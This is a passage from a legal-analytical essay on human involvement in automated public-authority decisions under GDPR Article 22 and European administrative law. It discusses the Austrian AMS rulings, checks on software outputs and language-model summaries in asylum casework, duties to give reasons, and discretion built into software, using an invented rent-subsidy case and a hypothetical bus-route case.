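AMS planned to require its advisers to use the system from January 2021. The data protection authority banned it in August 2020 because it lacked a legal basis. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but thought some might rely on the score alone, particularly as AMS was shortening consultations. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It reasoned that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention, and that whether advisers followed their guidelines was a separate matter.

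Two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), set aside the lower court's ruling. The judges pointed out that in SCHUFA, too, someone else, the bank, made the final decision. A possibly "purely formal" separation between the score and the later decision does not take the score outside Article 22. The training and instructions might show that advisers did not classify people exclusively by the score, but they did not rule out that the score was decisive.

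This test is stricter than asking whether a human really took part. Under the 2023 ruling, a decision could count as automated even if an adviser talks to the job seeker for half an hour and thinks seriously about the case, but follows the score on every doubtful point.

The judges did not decide whether AMAS was one. They sent the case back because the lower court had made no findings on what else advisers considered, how much weight they gave it, or how they were supposed to use the score. The answer mattered because the judges also saw no provision in the employment service statute that would satisfy the exception for decisions authorised by law.

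On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS, this time with findings about the advisers' work. PPC Land reports that advisers always interviewed the job seeker before assessing them and were authorised, or even obliged, to depart from a score they thought wrong. The system could not overwrite their corrections. Advisers could read an explanation of each classification and ask a designated colleague in the regional office to check whether it was plausible. Their training covered factors the model left out, such as motivation, debt and housing. AMS also tracked how often advisers changed the score, so that it could step in if they accepted it routinely.

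The court saw no sign that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite the safeguards, and it was not persuaded by expert reports that people tend to adopt a machine's recommendation. Its list of safeguards is the most useful any court has produced so far, but it mostly describes what AMS had arranged, and AMS had never introduced the mandatory nationwide version. The arrangements also had exceptions. According to training slides by AMS (2020), the score is a "second opinion" and advisers decide the group, unless a fixed AMS rule determines it, as for young people, or a separate "prospects check" reaches a different result from the adviser's.

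The victory had no practical effect. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the head of AMS says the service had to delete everything in autumn 2020, lost almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million, and will not revive the project. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in an EU agency's database, nevertheless describes the ruling as supporting continued use of the tool.

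The Supreme Administrative Court has since limited how far individuals can rely on SCHUFA, in a ruling of 11 June 2026 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A man wanted a credit agency to explain his score, which a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court thought it enough that such scores were generally decisive for what customers were offered. The Supreme Administrative Court held that the right to an explanation of an automated decision requires a finding that a particular decision about him rested on the score, and that a mere possibility is not enough. An applicant to a public authority can usually point to a particular measure, but may be unable to show how the official arrived at it unless the authority kept a record.

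### The bare signature

A signature is the least human involvement an authority can offer while still naming a person. Under section 18 of Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act (AVG), the official with power to approve a written decision must sign it. For electronic documents, a procedure that proves the official's identity and the document's authenticity can replace the signature.

The signature requirement establishes who approved the document and whether it is genuine, which matters for attribution and appeals. But an official can meet it without opening the file. If the official does nothing more than sign, the separation between the algorithm's output and the administrative measure is purely formal in the sense of the 2023 ruling, and Article 22 applies. A refusal can therefore be properly signed under administrative procedure law and still be a prohibited automated decision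 under data protection law.

The signature has some value as a starting point because it identifies someone a court can ask what they looked at, for how long, and what they could have done if they had disagreed.

### The British and Dutch tests

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then rewrote this part of it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", so it can no longer be argued that any click by a person is enough. The Act does not define meaningful involvement, but decision-makers must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Part 5, *Data protection and privacy*, also allows a minister to specify by regulation cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. In principle, a minister could use that power to count little more than a signature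 as meaningful.

The larger change affects decisions that fail the test, because authorities may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people, let them make representations, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, describes the reform as a shift from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards, a phrase quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. While Parliament was considering the bill, the legal charity Public Law Project objected that the change would remove people's existing protection for all decisions except those using sensitive data.

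An authority in the UK thus has less reason to pretend that a human decided, because automating a decision no longer makes it unlawful in most cases. It still has some reason to do so, since these particular safeguards do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement.

The ICO published its first detailed interpretation of the new rules, the draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation on 31 March. The accompanying impact assessment (ICO, 2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Chambers' legal commentary *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, employers must ensure that a human can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. LOTI adds that review should be timely, competent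 and more than a token gesture.

The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), uses almost the same phrase, "meaningful human intervention", but under the unchanged EU prohibition. In October 2024 it advised that an authority needs no special law for automated risk selection, in which software picks out people or files for closer examination, if the selection leads to such intervention and the authority has examined the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassesses it periodically. In a letter to the Senate (Eerste Kamer), the government summarised the condition as requiring that any consequences for the person begin only after the human has intervened.

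Timing is a useful test because an authority can check it from its own records. If a tax office stops a family's payments as soon as the software flags the family, and an official looks at the file only a month later, the flag has already had its effect, however thorough the official is.

It is not enough on its own, though, because a decision can wait for an official who then follows the score. The Dutch government accepted this when members of parliament asked about SCHUFA. According to the records of the Staten-Generaal, it answered that a decision depending mainly on an automatically generated probability is automated even if a human takes the final step, and that the regulator's advice applies this view without weakening it. In July 2025 the regulator issued practical guidance for organisations on making human intervention meaningful, announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

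### What the Digital Omnibus did to Article 22

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, had changed nothing as of June 2026. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) both criticised the Commission for wanting to move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions and make such decisions easier.

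Member state governments were apparently unconvinced as well. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to their delegations on 20 February, and a Council draft examined in EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. That draft was a negotiating text, not an agreed position. The part of the package on artificial intelligence was provisionally agreed on 7 May, but by then the two parts had diverged sharply, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

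Public authorities probably had less at stake than banks or employers. The Commission kept authorisation by law as one of the permitted grounds, and an authority that wanted to automate refusals would still have needed such a law.

### Five criteria and three officials

The rulings and guidance point to five factors that make human involvement real, though no statute lists them. Officials need the authority to change the result before it takes effect, enough time for the kind of case in front of them, and information beyond the output, including facts the system did not use. They also need the competence to understand both the rule and the system's limits, and they should sometimes depart from the output.

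To take a real part in the decision, an official needs authority, time, information and competence, and having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. A well-trained official with an hour per file but no power to reject the result has no real part in the decision. Departures from the software's results are evidence of involvement, but not a condition for it. If the software made no mistakes in a given month, a conscientious official would have nothing to change, and a quota for departures would force them to change correct results.

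The first example is a clerk in the invented city who approves 200 outputs an hour, or one every 18 seconds. At that rate, the clerk could get through all 3,000 proposed refusals in 15 hours. Eighteen seconds may be enough to compare a number plate in a photograph with the number on a fine, but it is not enough to open a pay slip and notice back pay that the software should have left out. For the rent subsidy, the clerk's involvement therefore fails for lack of time, even if the clerk is competent and free to reject anything.

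Article 22 protects each person individually, so care taken over one applicant's file does not help another. The clerk's speed is only an average, and spending five seconds on each of 190 easy files would leave more than four minutes for each of the other ten. Those ten applicants may get a human decision, but the other 190 do not, so the city would need a law that authorises automated decisions for them.

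The second official has time and information but must give written reasons for departing from the output, though not for following it. Such a rule has a respectable purpose, since unexplained departures can hide favouritism and make it impossible to learn from the software's mistakes. The official formally has full authority, but because disagreeing always takes extra effort, the official will tend to follow the output in doubtful cases.

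How much this matters depends on the burden. Having to write one line of explanation probably won't make the human involvement unreal, but having to write a two-page memo that a superior must approve might. If a separate check suggests that about 60 of the 3,000 proposed refusals are wrong, and the record of departures shows that officials have changed only three, at least 57 wrong refusals have got through, and the city should suspect that its rule is one of the causes. Requiring officials to give a short reason for agreeing too would remove the imbalance, though they could paste in the same sentence each time.

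The third official studies the file, records a provisional view and only then sees the score. This is the strongest of the three arrangements, because the official must have formed a view before there was a score to follow. It can still fail if officials then abandon their own view. Suppose that reviewers assess 1,000 files, disagree with the score in 100 of them, and then switch to the score's answer in 95 of those. Although they assessed every file, the score determined the outcome in 95 of the 100 cases where it could have made a difference.

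Whether that amounts to drawing strongly on the score depends on why they switched. Some may have gone back to the file and found a document they had missed, so the score served as a second opinion and the decision was still theirs. Others may have assumed the score was more reliable than their own judgment. Because the reviewers recorded their first view, the city can at least count the switches and ask for the reasons, which it cannot do with officials who see the score from the start.

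## Reviewing a result before the measure is adopted

An official with the authority and time to change a result also needs a way to find out whether it is wrong. In output verification, the official checks that the input data are correct and current, that the program applied the legal rule in force, and that the result follows from the two. The official then looks for anything particular to the case that the program missed, and considers what the person affected has said. After these steps, the official confirms, changes or rejects the output and writes down why.

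The Italian courts have not turned these steps into a checklist. The closest wording is probably in judgment 881 of 2020, which *Riflessioni sul controllo giudiziale del potere* (Santangeli, 2024) quotes. The judgment requires an algorithm to be knowable so that people can verify whether its criteria, premises and results comply with the law and with the authority's aims. The criteria are the rule and the premises are the facts, so this wording covers the first three checks. The other two come from the ordinary duty to look at the whole file and take account of what people submit.

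### The refused applicant's file

The refused applicant in the invented city has wages of €16,500, which is below the €18,000 limit. The software put her over the limit by also counting €2,400 of back pay for the previous year's work, which the regulation excludes.

The official starts by checking the data. Santangeli repeats the programmers' saying "trash in, trash out", and EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The official opens the pay slips and finds that both amounts are correct and belong to the right person. However, the employer's payroll office recorded the back pay by the date of payment, and the city needs to know when the applicant did the work. Tomassi (2026), in *Garanzie e limiti all'uso dei sistemi d'intelligenza artificiale nel procedimento amministrativo*, cites the view that data quality suffers most when the people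 who collect data and the people who use them don't talk to each other. So the official has to check what a figure means as well as whether someone copied it correctly.

This check requires access to the data. In the dispute behind judgment 4929 of 2025, some people wanted to see another party's farm-subsidy file. The authority replied that an automated central system handled the subsidies and that it could extract the data only through the body running that system. The Council of State rejected this excuse. The case was about access to documents, but Botti points out that such an answer could suggest that the authority had decided without having the facts. If the input is a measurement, the official must also check the instrument. Galetta and D'Ancona report a 2023 ruling by Italy's Court of Cassation that automatic traffic fines are lawful only if the detection device has technical approval.

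The official then checks the rule by comparing the conditions in the program with the regulation. Few officials can read code, so they need a list of the conditions in plain language. This comparison reveals the error, because the regulation excludes back pay and the list does not. The official must use the regulation itself, because the specification that the city gave its programmers may contain the same omission. Tomassi suggests that officials should be able to consult the programmer at this point, because the programmer of "if … then" software can explain which variables it uses, what instructions it follows and how much each variable counts.

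The third check is whether the result follows. An official can recalculate a rule-based result. Here, the program correctly added €16,500 and €2,400 to get €18,900, which is €900 over the limit. But under the regulation the applicant's income is €16,500, which is €1,500 below the limit, so an official who checks only the arithmetic will confirm a wrong refusal.

Recalculation is more useful against other faults, such as a program that applies the limit for two people to a family of four. Some formulas are too complex to recalculate by hand, such as those Galetta and D'Ancona mention, which the Italian culture ministry uses to distribute money to the performing arts. An official would need a separate spreadsheet or a second program to check those results. Santangeli goes further and imagines additional algorithms that would test whether a decision holds up under a different logic, perhaps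 a more human one. A second program helps only if somebody wrote it independently, working from the legal text. If both programs were based on the city's faulty specification, both would produce €18,900.

The official then looks for facts that the program has no field for. Botti describes an extreme case, which the Council of State dealt with in judgment 8537 of October 2024. A company had to use a particular program to apply for agricultural aid, but the program was too rigid for the company to declare all its activities. The judges said that the software had ended up replacing the law. An official who looked only at the completed form would have found nothing missing, because the form had no place for the missing activities. In the invented city, the equivalent might be an employer's letter explaining the back pay, which the applicant attached but the software did not take into account.

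Suppose she also wrote in the comments box that the €2,400 was for last year's work. Her comment identifies the mistake, and the official has to read and address it, not just record that she commented.

The official now changes the income to €16,500, checks the remaining conditions and, if she meets them, adopts a grant. If the file had been too incomplete for a decision, the official would have rejected the output and gone back to collecting evidence. The record only needs to state which documents the official opened, which version of the regulation they used, and that the program wrongly counted €2,400 of back pay. A copy should go to whoever maintains the software, because 59 other people have the same problem.

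### A check that the court accepted

The Council of State has approved at least one authority's verification. In judgment 4297 of April 2023, as Botti quotes it, the judges described computer tools as an easier way of carrying out an investigation. Such a tool cannot depart from the rules and criteria that govern the procedure, even if it counts as artificial intelligence. The authority must verify that the tool worked correctly and that its results fit the rules and aims set for the power it is exercising. The judges found that the authority in that case had properly verified that the tool applied the criteria laid down by law.

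The judges added that the criteria come from the legal rule and not from the tool, so the official should compare the result with the rule. An authority that shows only that its software ran as designed has not met the standard, since the design may be wrong. But the passage does not require the authority to redo the tool's work by hand, and the judges accepted that economy and speed are good reasons for using a tool.

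A similar check in the invented city would cover the rule and the calculation and would expose the missing clause, but it would not reveal an outdated pay slip or an unread letter. So judgment 4297 is good authority for comparing results with the law, but it doesn't settle how thoroughly an official must read each file.

### Scores and drafts

The steps above suit rule-based software, but they require different work when the output is a score from a machine-learning model or text from a language model.

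| Step | Machine-learning score | Draft or summary by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Check the facts about this person, and whether the model learned from comparable cases | Check that the model received the whole file, including late documents |
| Rule | Ask whether the law lets the authority rely on the factors used, as there is no written rule to compare | Look up every provision and precedent in the text |
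| Result | Test the score against evidence the model did not use | Trace each factual statement to a document, then search the file for omissions |
| Particular facts | Look for circumstances that were not among the inputs | Look for unusual details that have become a stock phrase |
| Party's statements | Weigh them separately if the model did not use them | Compare the summary with the person's own words |

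The regional administrative court of Campania has praised algorithms for always giving the same outcome from the same variables. Tomassi objects that this is true only of deterministic "if … then" programs. A learned model has no written rule that an official could use to recalculate the outcome, so the official has to judge the model by its results. Santangeli particularly emphasizes this empirical check, and adds that models seem to get harder to explain as their performance improves.

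Suppose the city adds a learned model that scores applications for the risk of false information, and one application scores 0.8. The official can check what happened to earlier applications with similar scores. If officials investigated 100 of them and found false information in only 30, the score justifies a closer look at the file but not a refusal. The official might then ask the landlord to confirm the lease. This evidence has to be independent of the model. If the model already used the city's housing register, finding the same suspicious entry there provides no new evidence.

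Technical methods can help a little. Tomassi describes LIME, which builds a simpler model that is easier to interpret, and SHAP, which compares combinations of inputs to estimate how much each input matters. She doubts that these methods transfer well to legal work. An official can learn from them that a recent change of address raised the score, but must still decide whether that is grounds for suspicion.

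An official needs to check a language model's draft for both invented facts and omissions. To find invented facts, the official looks in the file for the source of each statement. Finding omissions takes much more work, because nothing in a fluent summary marks where a fact is missing. To be sure of finding them, someone has to read the original file, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

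The Home Office, the British interior ministry, has tested this in asylum cases. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcripts of interviews with asylum seekers, and a companion tool searches for and summarises policy information about their countries of origin. The Home Office ran small pilots between May and December 2024 and estimated that the summaries could save 23 minutes per case. It describes both tools as aids that cannot replace any part of the decision.

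According to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, technical specialists reviewed every summary before a decision-maker could use it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. Of the people who used the remaining summaries, 23% said they were not fully confident in the information.

The 9% is the share of summaries that specialists found to be faulty, so the true share is higher if they missed any. It also counts a wrong date the same as an omitted account of torture, although the omission could lead to someone being denied protection. The 23% measures users' confidence, and a user may doubt a summary that is good. Neither figure measures how many faults ordinary decision-makers would catch, because the specialists had already removed the faults they found.

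According to EIN, an immigration law information service, the Home Office reviewed the outcomes and saw no apparent effect on the quality of decisions, but this finding applies only to summaries that a specialist had approved. Without the specialists, about 90 in every 1,000 summaries given to decision-makers would have been faulty. EIN also reports that the summaries lacked source references, so a decision-maker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for the passage. References would make invented details much easier to catch, but would do little to reveal omissions.

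The government said in its answer that the summarisation tool was not yet in operational use, but by June 2026 it apparently was. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a critical briefing for parliamentarians, Alsherif and Deen (2026) write that the Home Office is using both tools in asylum casework and that this could be unlawful. They identify the underlying model as GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best available. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the Home Office would need to measure that again on its own transcripts.

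### Why "the system refused" is not a reason

Article 3 of Italy's Law 241 of 1990 requires authorities to give reasons for their measures. Judgment 7003, which the Campania court issued on 14 November 2022, is the leading case on how this duty applies to automated results.

A farm owner in the province of Salerno had received an allowance that compensates farmers for the disadvantages of working in mountain areas. The agricultural payments agency, AGEA, had calculated it from the altitude and slope of the land, using a formula published in the calls for applications. Tomassi gives the sums as €23,729.84 for 2018 and €19,709.67 for 2019. AGEA later recalculated both years with what it called simply the "new algorithm" and told the farmer that it had paid too much.

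According to Sforna's (2023) note on the judgment, *Le garanzie di conoscibilità degli algoritmi e l'esigenza di assicurare un controllo*, AGEA had referred vaguely to the legislation in force, to indications from the European Commission and to a different method of calculation. It did not identify the rules that allowed it to reopen payments it had already settled, say what the new algorithm was, or explain in lay terms how it worked. The farmer had complained that this also made it impossible to put forward anything that might have prevented the recalculation. The court annulled AGEA's notices for inadequate reasons and for breach of the farmer's right to take part in the procedure, without having to decide whether the new sums were correct.

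According to the administrative courts' bulletin, Giustizia Amministrativa's *Newsletter n. 43 del 21 novembre 2022* (2022), an algorithm can never lower the level of procedural protection, and the duty to give reasons becomes stronger. The authority must translate the automated process into the legal rule behind it, so that the person affected can mount a defence and a court can review the decision. Sforna adds that, in the court's view, the official must be able to step in at any time, talk to the person concerned and verify the data before the program processes them.

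"The system refused" fails this test because it identifies only the source of the result. A reason connects a fact to a rule, and this sentence contains neither. Tomassi explains that attaching the source code does not help because most people cannot read it, and a bare reference to the software's calculation has the same defect. She thinks a person of average education should be able to understand how the algorithm worked.

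For the refused applicant, "income €18,900, limit €18,000" would be an improvement, but a proper reason would state that the city counted €16,500 in wages and €2,400 in back pay, and cite the provision for counting each. To write that, an official would have to look up the provision on back pay, and would find that back pay should not be counted. Tomassi argues more generally that the duty to give reasons is also a guarantee of human oversight, because it forces the official to examine the result critically.

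This works only if the official does the reasoning. A language model can write a polished justification for the €18,900 refusal in seconds and cite the right statute. If the official pastes it in, the measure contains reasons, but they don't explain why anybody in the city thought the refusal was right. Tomassi calls reasons "apparent" when they are formally present but don't allow anyone to check the use of power.

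Her remedy is for the authority to explain why it chose the system, how the system selected and combined the data, and why the authority followed or departed from the result. This is sensible for a complicated or risky system. For a rent subsidy, the explanation of why the city bought the software would be identical in all 3,000 refusals and would help almost nobody. The city could publish that explanation once and limit the refusal letters to the facts, the rule and the official's own assessment.

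Machine learning creates a harder problem. In *Decisione amministrativa e intelligenza artificiale*, Carullo treats the reasons given for machine learning decisions separately from those given for decisions by rule-based programs. Tomassi argues that stronger reasons cannot make up for a model's opacity, and that administrative procedures should therefore use only simpler systems for now.

That conclusion seems right where a score determines the content of the measure, but too broad where officials only use the score to decide where to look. The Italian tax authority, for instance, uses machine learning to analyse suspicious patterns. If a later audit turns up a false invoice, that invoice is the reason for the assessment, and the taxpayer can dispute it without knowing anything about the model. The invoice does not explain why the authority picked the taxpayer, which they may still want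 to know, particularly if they suspect discrimination.

Tomassi doubts that many officials could contest the technical process in a particular case, and expects that fear of liability for a harmful decision will also lead them to follow the software. She hopes that giving fuller reasons, whether they follow its output or depart from it, will help officials overcome that fear.

### Whether a full check cancels the gain in speed

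One objection is that an official who does all this has investigated the case again, which Botti warns against. Open Rights Group, the digital rights organisation Alsherif works for, makes a related complaint about the Home Office tools, arguing that human verification increases the workload.

For rule-based software, the objection is weaker than it looks. Most of the work in an investigation is collecting evidence, which is already in the file when the official reviews it. Whether the program matches the regulation does not depend on the applicant, so the city can check this once for each version and after that just confirm that the version is current. An independent program can redo the calculations. The official then only has to check whether the documents support the figures, look for anything unusual in the file, and review what the applicant said.

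Suppose handling an application from scratch takes 40 minutes and this shorter review takes six. For 10,000 applications, that comes to about 6,670 hours for full handling and 1,000 for review. Even if the city reviewed every file, it would keep 85% of the time an unchecked system would save. It could save more by reviewing only some files, but it would have to choose them well.

Skipping the review also causes delays later. Santangeli argues that authorities that automate to save time have even more reason to manage the procedure properly, because they can lose the time they saved if a court annuls the result. AGEA's recalculation was presumably quick, but four years after the first of the two payment years, the agency had no valid demand for the money.

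The objection is much stronger for AI-written summaries. If the 23-minute saving applies to each usable summary and 9 summaries are rejected in 100 asylum cases, the other 91 save 2,093 minutes, or about 21 minutes per case. If checking a summary takes longer than that, the Home Office loses time. The 23-minute estimate seems to cover only the decision-maker's reading, so the specialists' time would have to be subtracted from the saving.

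Checking a summary completely for omissions means reading the whole transcript, as decision-makers did before they had the tool. The authority saves time only if it checks less and accepts that it will miss some omissions. This may be tolerable for a summary of a complaint about street lighting. In an asylum case, where one missing sentence can decide whether someone is sent back to danger, it would be safer for the decision-maker to still read the transcript and use the summary as an index to it, with references.

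## Discretionary choices written into the system

An official who corrects the back-pay error in the rent-subsidy case can compare the result with the regulation, but no such comparison is possible for a discretionary decision. Software can weigh the interests only if somebody has assigned each one a weight beforehand or trained a model to derive the weights, so part of the choice is made before the case arises. The official can still confirm or reject the output, but may never learn that a different weighing was possible.

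Ferrari Zumbini calls this the anticipation of discretion. The choice is made earlier, when the program is set up, and an engineer now shares it with the civil servant. She sees a danger that political choices will be hidden in code that nobody debates, and an opposite danger that the program will apply them so uniformly that unusual cases get no fair hearing.

### A bus stop moved 900 metres

For the 2026 comparative study that she led, researchers wrote seven hypothetical cases, including one on this issue, and asked experts on different legal systems how their own law would resolve them (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026, *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies*). *Case 4* (Zußner, 2026) contains the answers on bus routes, with a different expert or pair of experts contributing for each system.

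Wantaa, an imaginary city, wants to reorganise its central bus routes. Residents send in comments and documents through an online platform, and an outside company's AI program, which uses a large language model, produces a new network. The company keeps the code secret, and nobody can say how the program arrived at the plan. The city finds the plan "efficient, rational, and sustainable" and adopts it without changes. Mrs Fritz, apparently an older resident, had asked the city to keep the stop near her home, but the plan moves it 900 metres away.

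Before adopting the plan, an official could check that buses fit down the streets and that the timetable works, but passing both checks would not settle whether the stop should move. Suppose the new route saves one minute for each of 3,000 passengers a day, while 200 others have to walk 12 minutes more. The passengers gain 3,000 minutes and the walkers lose 2,400. If the program counts all minutes equally, the new route comes out ahead by 600 minutes. If it counts a minute of walking as one and a half minutes on the bus, the walkers' loss rises to 3,600 and the old route comes out ahead.

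The result reverses at a weight of 1.25. The right weight depends on how much the city is willing to ask of people like Mrs Fritz so that others arrive sooner, so passenger counts cannot show whether it is above or below 1.25. But an official who receives one finished plan, with a note that total travel time falls by 600 minutes a day, will probably take the figure as a plain fact. Ferrari Zumbini thinks that a city which accepts a single plan also accepts the balance built into it, so that a technician has exercised the discretion, perhaps without noticing.

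### Asking for several plans

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, who wrote the German answer to Case 4, suggest that the city request three or four plans, each weighting factors such as labour costs or the maximum walk to a stop differently. They expect no plan to be objectively best, so the city still has to choose between them. The choice for Mrs Fritz's stop might look like this, using invented figures:

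| Plan | Bus time saved per day | Extra walking per day | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route, stop moved | 3,000 minutes | 2,400 minutes | None |
| Old route, stop kept | None | None | None |
| Fast route, plus a minibus to the old stop | 3,000 minutes | None | €90,000 |

The official can now see who is disadvantaged by the faster route, and that sparing them would cost €90,000 a year. Whether to spend that money is a question for the council, and councillors can answer it without understanding the program.

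Offering the council several plans doesn't remove the earlier choices, though. With five factors and three possible weights for each, there are 243 combinations, and whoever picks the four that reach the council has a good deal of influence. A supplier could present the plan it prefers alongside three that no one would want. It would be safer for the city to set the weights itself and ask what plan each set produces.

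A language model asked for a plan that gives walking more weight can produce one with a convincing explanation, but the explanation doesn't prove that the model applied that weight, or any weight. The city would have to measure each plan separately. Anyone with a map and the passenger counts can do this, however the plan was produced. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer add that the company could disclose the program's target, weights and limits for walking and waiting without handing over the code.

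### Where the law draws the line

The invented city from the earlier examples also has a hardship fund. The fund's regulation lets the city choose which families in serious difficulty to help. Rule-based software awards up to 40 points for rent arrears, 30 for illness and 30 for dependent children, and proposes a payment for families that score 60 or more. One family scores 55, but the software has no field for recording that the heating in the family's building has just failed for the winter.

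In Germany, the program could not send this family a refusal on its own. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to pay. A margin of assessment exists where the courts largely leave it to the authority to judge whether a vague condition is met, as they do with exam marks.

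Ludwigs and Velling report that Section 35a has been in force since 1 January 2017. Guckelberger (2024) notes in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that most German states have copied it. A typical provision permitting automation is Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, which lets regional broadcasters automate their fee notices under the same limit.

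The German rule exists because a program can only handle situations for which somebody has already fixed an answer. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, describe the intended division of labour, in which machines free civil servants for atypical cases and for work that needs judgement and empathy. The ban can be defended even for ordinary cases, where an official following the fund's settled practice would merely repeat what the program does, because somebody has to notice which families are not ordinary. This program would treat the family without heating as a routine 55.

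A more serious weakness is that section 35a covers only *fully* automated decisions. If an official signs the proposed refusal, the section does not apply, even if the refusal was based entirely on the points. It would not help Mrs Fritz either, since the city itself adopted the bus plan. The German experts think a court would not even hear her case, because no law gives an individual a right to public transport.

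The Spanish region of Aragon enacted a similar ban in 2021 on automating acts that require subjective criteria. Ferrari Zumbini approves of keeping value judgements away from machines, but points out that such bans exclude many possible uses in social policy and resource allocation. Nyman-Metcalf (2026), in *Case 1*, describes Estonian disputes over permits to fell forest, in which litigants complained, among other things, that AI had taken decisions involving discretion. The court held that the forestry authority remains responsible for the legality and justification of a decision even when a program proposes it.

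French law focuses less on the kind of power than on whether the authority can explain the result. The data protection statute requires the authority to control the processing and any changes to it, so that it can explain to a person in detail how the program handled their case. On request, the authority must also disclose the parameters and any weights it applied to that person, so the family could find out where its 55 points came from.

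The Constitutional Council reviewed these rules in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. It accepted individual decisions based on an algorithm alone, partly because the program applies rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance. The person concerned must also be able to ask for an administrative review, in which the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone. The Council concluded from the authority's duty of control that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation cannot be the sole basis for such a decision.

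The points program would pass this test, and a model that retrained itself every night on new cases would fail. It is less clear whether a model that the city trained once and then froze would pass. Such a model no longer revises its rules, so the ban on self-revising algorithms may not apply, but the city must still explain in detail how it treated a particular family, which it could not do with many models. These safeguards protect people against individual decisions. The French expert, Lanna, thinks that moving a bus stop is not an individual decision. On that view, Mrs Fritz could bring only an ordinary action against the plan and would have no special right to see the weights.

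### Tying one's own hands

English law allows authorities to automate discretion unless a rule or some other obligation prevents it. However, an authority that has discretion must not "fetter" it by binding itself to a rigid rule and refusing to consider whether a case deserves different treatment, because Parliament could have enacted a fixed rule if it had wanted one.

The rule leaves room for thresholds. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders, and the ministry refused it investment grants because the cylinders cost about £20 each and its policy excluded items under £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. An authority may have a policy precise enough to be called a rule, provided that it will listen to anyone with something new to say. The hardship fund could therefore keep its 60-point threshold, but it would act unlawfully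 if staff told the family that the heating made no difference because the computer had no box for it.

Anthony, who wrote the British answer to Case 4, thinks that Wantaa probably broke this rule by accepting the plan without question. Since the process was opaque, he infers that officials could not have seen the relevant material. Parona, who answered for EU law, instead treats the city's remark that the plan was efficient, rational and sustainable as evidence of a human assessment, though a brief and very generic one. He also thinks a shift of 900 metres is unlikely to count as manifestly irrational.

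Anthony has the stronger argument. The remark would fit almost any bus plan, so a court can learn very little from it about whether anyone assessed this one. But fettering may not be quite the right name for the fault, because Wantaa took one decision about a whole network rather than applying a rigid policy to a series of cases. The complaint seems to fit better under a related English rule, that an authority may not let somebody else take its decision.

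Dutch law reaches a similar result through the duty to give reasons. Moving a bus stop requires a traffic order, which must state the interests involved and how the authority weighed them. Judges are reluctant to redo the weighing, but Verboeket and Van den Brink, the Dutch experts, expect the order to fail because Wantaa cannot show how it weighed the interests. The city would have to explain which data the program used and how they rationally led to the decision. However, Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman warn in the American answer that a city that loses for lack of proper reasons can probably issue the same plan again with better ones.

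Italian courts accept software in discretionary decisions if an official can depart from the result, as the December 2019 judgment on the teacher transfers shows. Ferrari Zumbini calls this dual discretion. The authority exercises part of the discretion when it chooses weights and thresholds, and the official exercises the rest when reviewing the individual result. For the family without heating, the Italian and English answers are almost the same. The official needs to be free to pay at 55 points and to know that the city chose the 60-point threshold.

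### Is software just discretion exercised in advance?

Primerano sees no cause for alarm in this, because authorities have always settled in advance how they will use their discretion, through plans, directives, circulars and published criteria. Italian law requires them to publish criteria before they hand out grants. An algorithm does the same in technical form. He argues that the authority is using part of its power earlier, not giving it up or limiting it. It must then act consistently with its own standards, but it can still choose the solution that best suits a particular case. People gain because they can predict the result and hold the authority to its standards.

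This argument is convincing for the hardship fund if the city publishes the points table. A patients' group can then argue that 30 points for illness is too few, the council can vote on it, and a refused family can check its own score. Such a table may be fairer than having 20 officials each judge serious difficulty by a private standard.

Much depends, however, on whether authorities publish their criteria before deciding. Primerano cites the administrative lawyer Police's observation that if the criteria served only impartiality, authorities could keep them internal and reveal them with the final decision. Secret weights can make decisions consistent, but nobody can contest them in time, and in Wantaa even the city did not know them.

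Treating the software itself as the published criteria also turns programming errors into rules. If the council votes for 30 points for illness and a programmer types 20, the authority's rule would be 20 points. It makes more sense to treat the text that the council adopted as the exercise of discretion, and the program as a possibly faulty attempt to carry it out.

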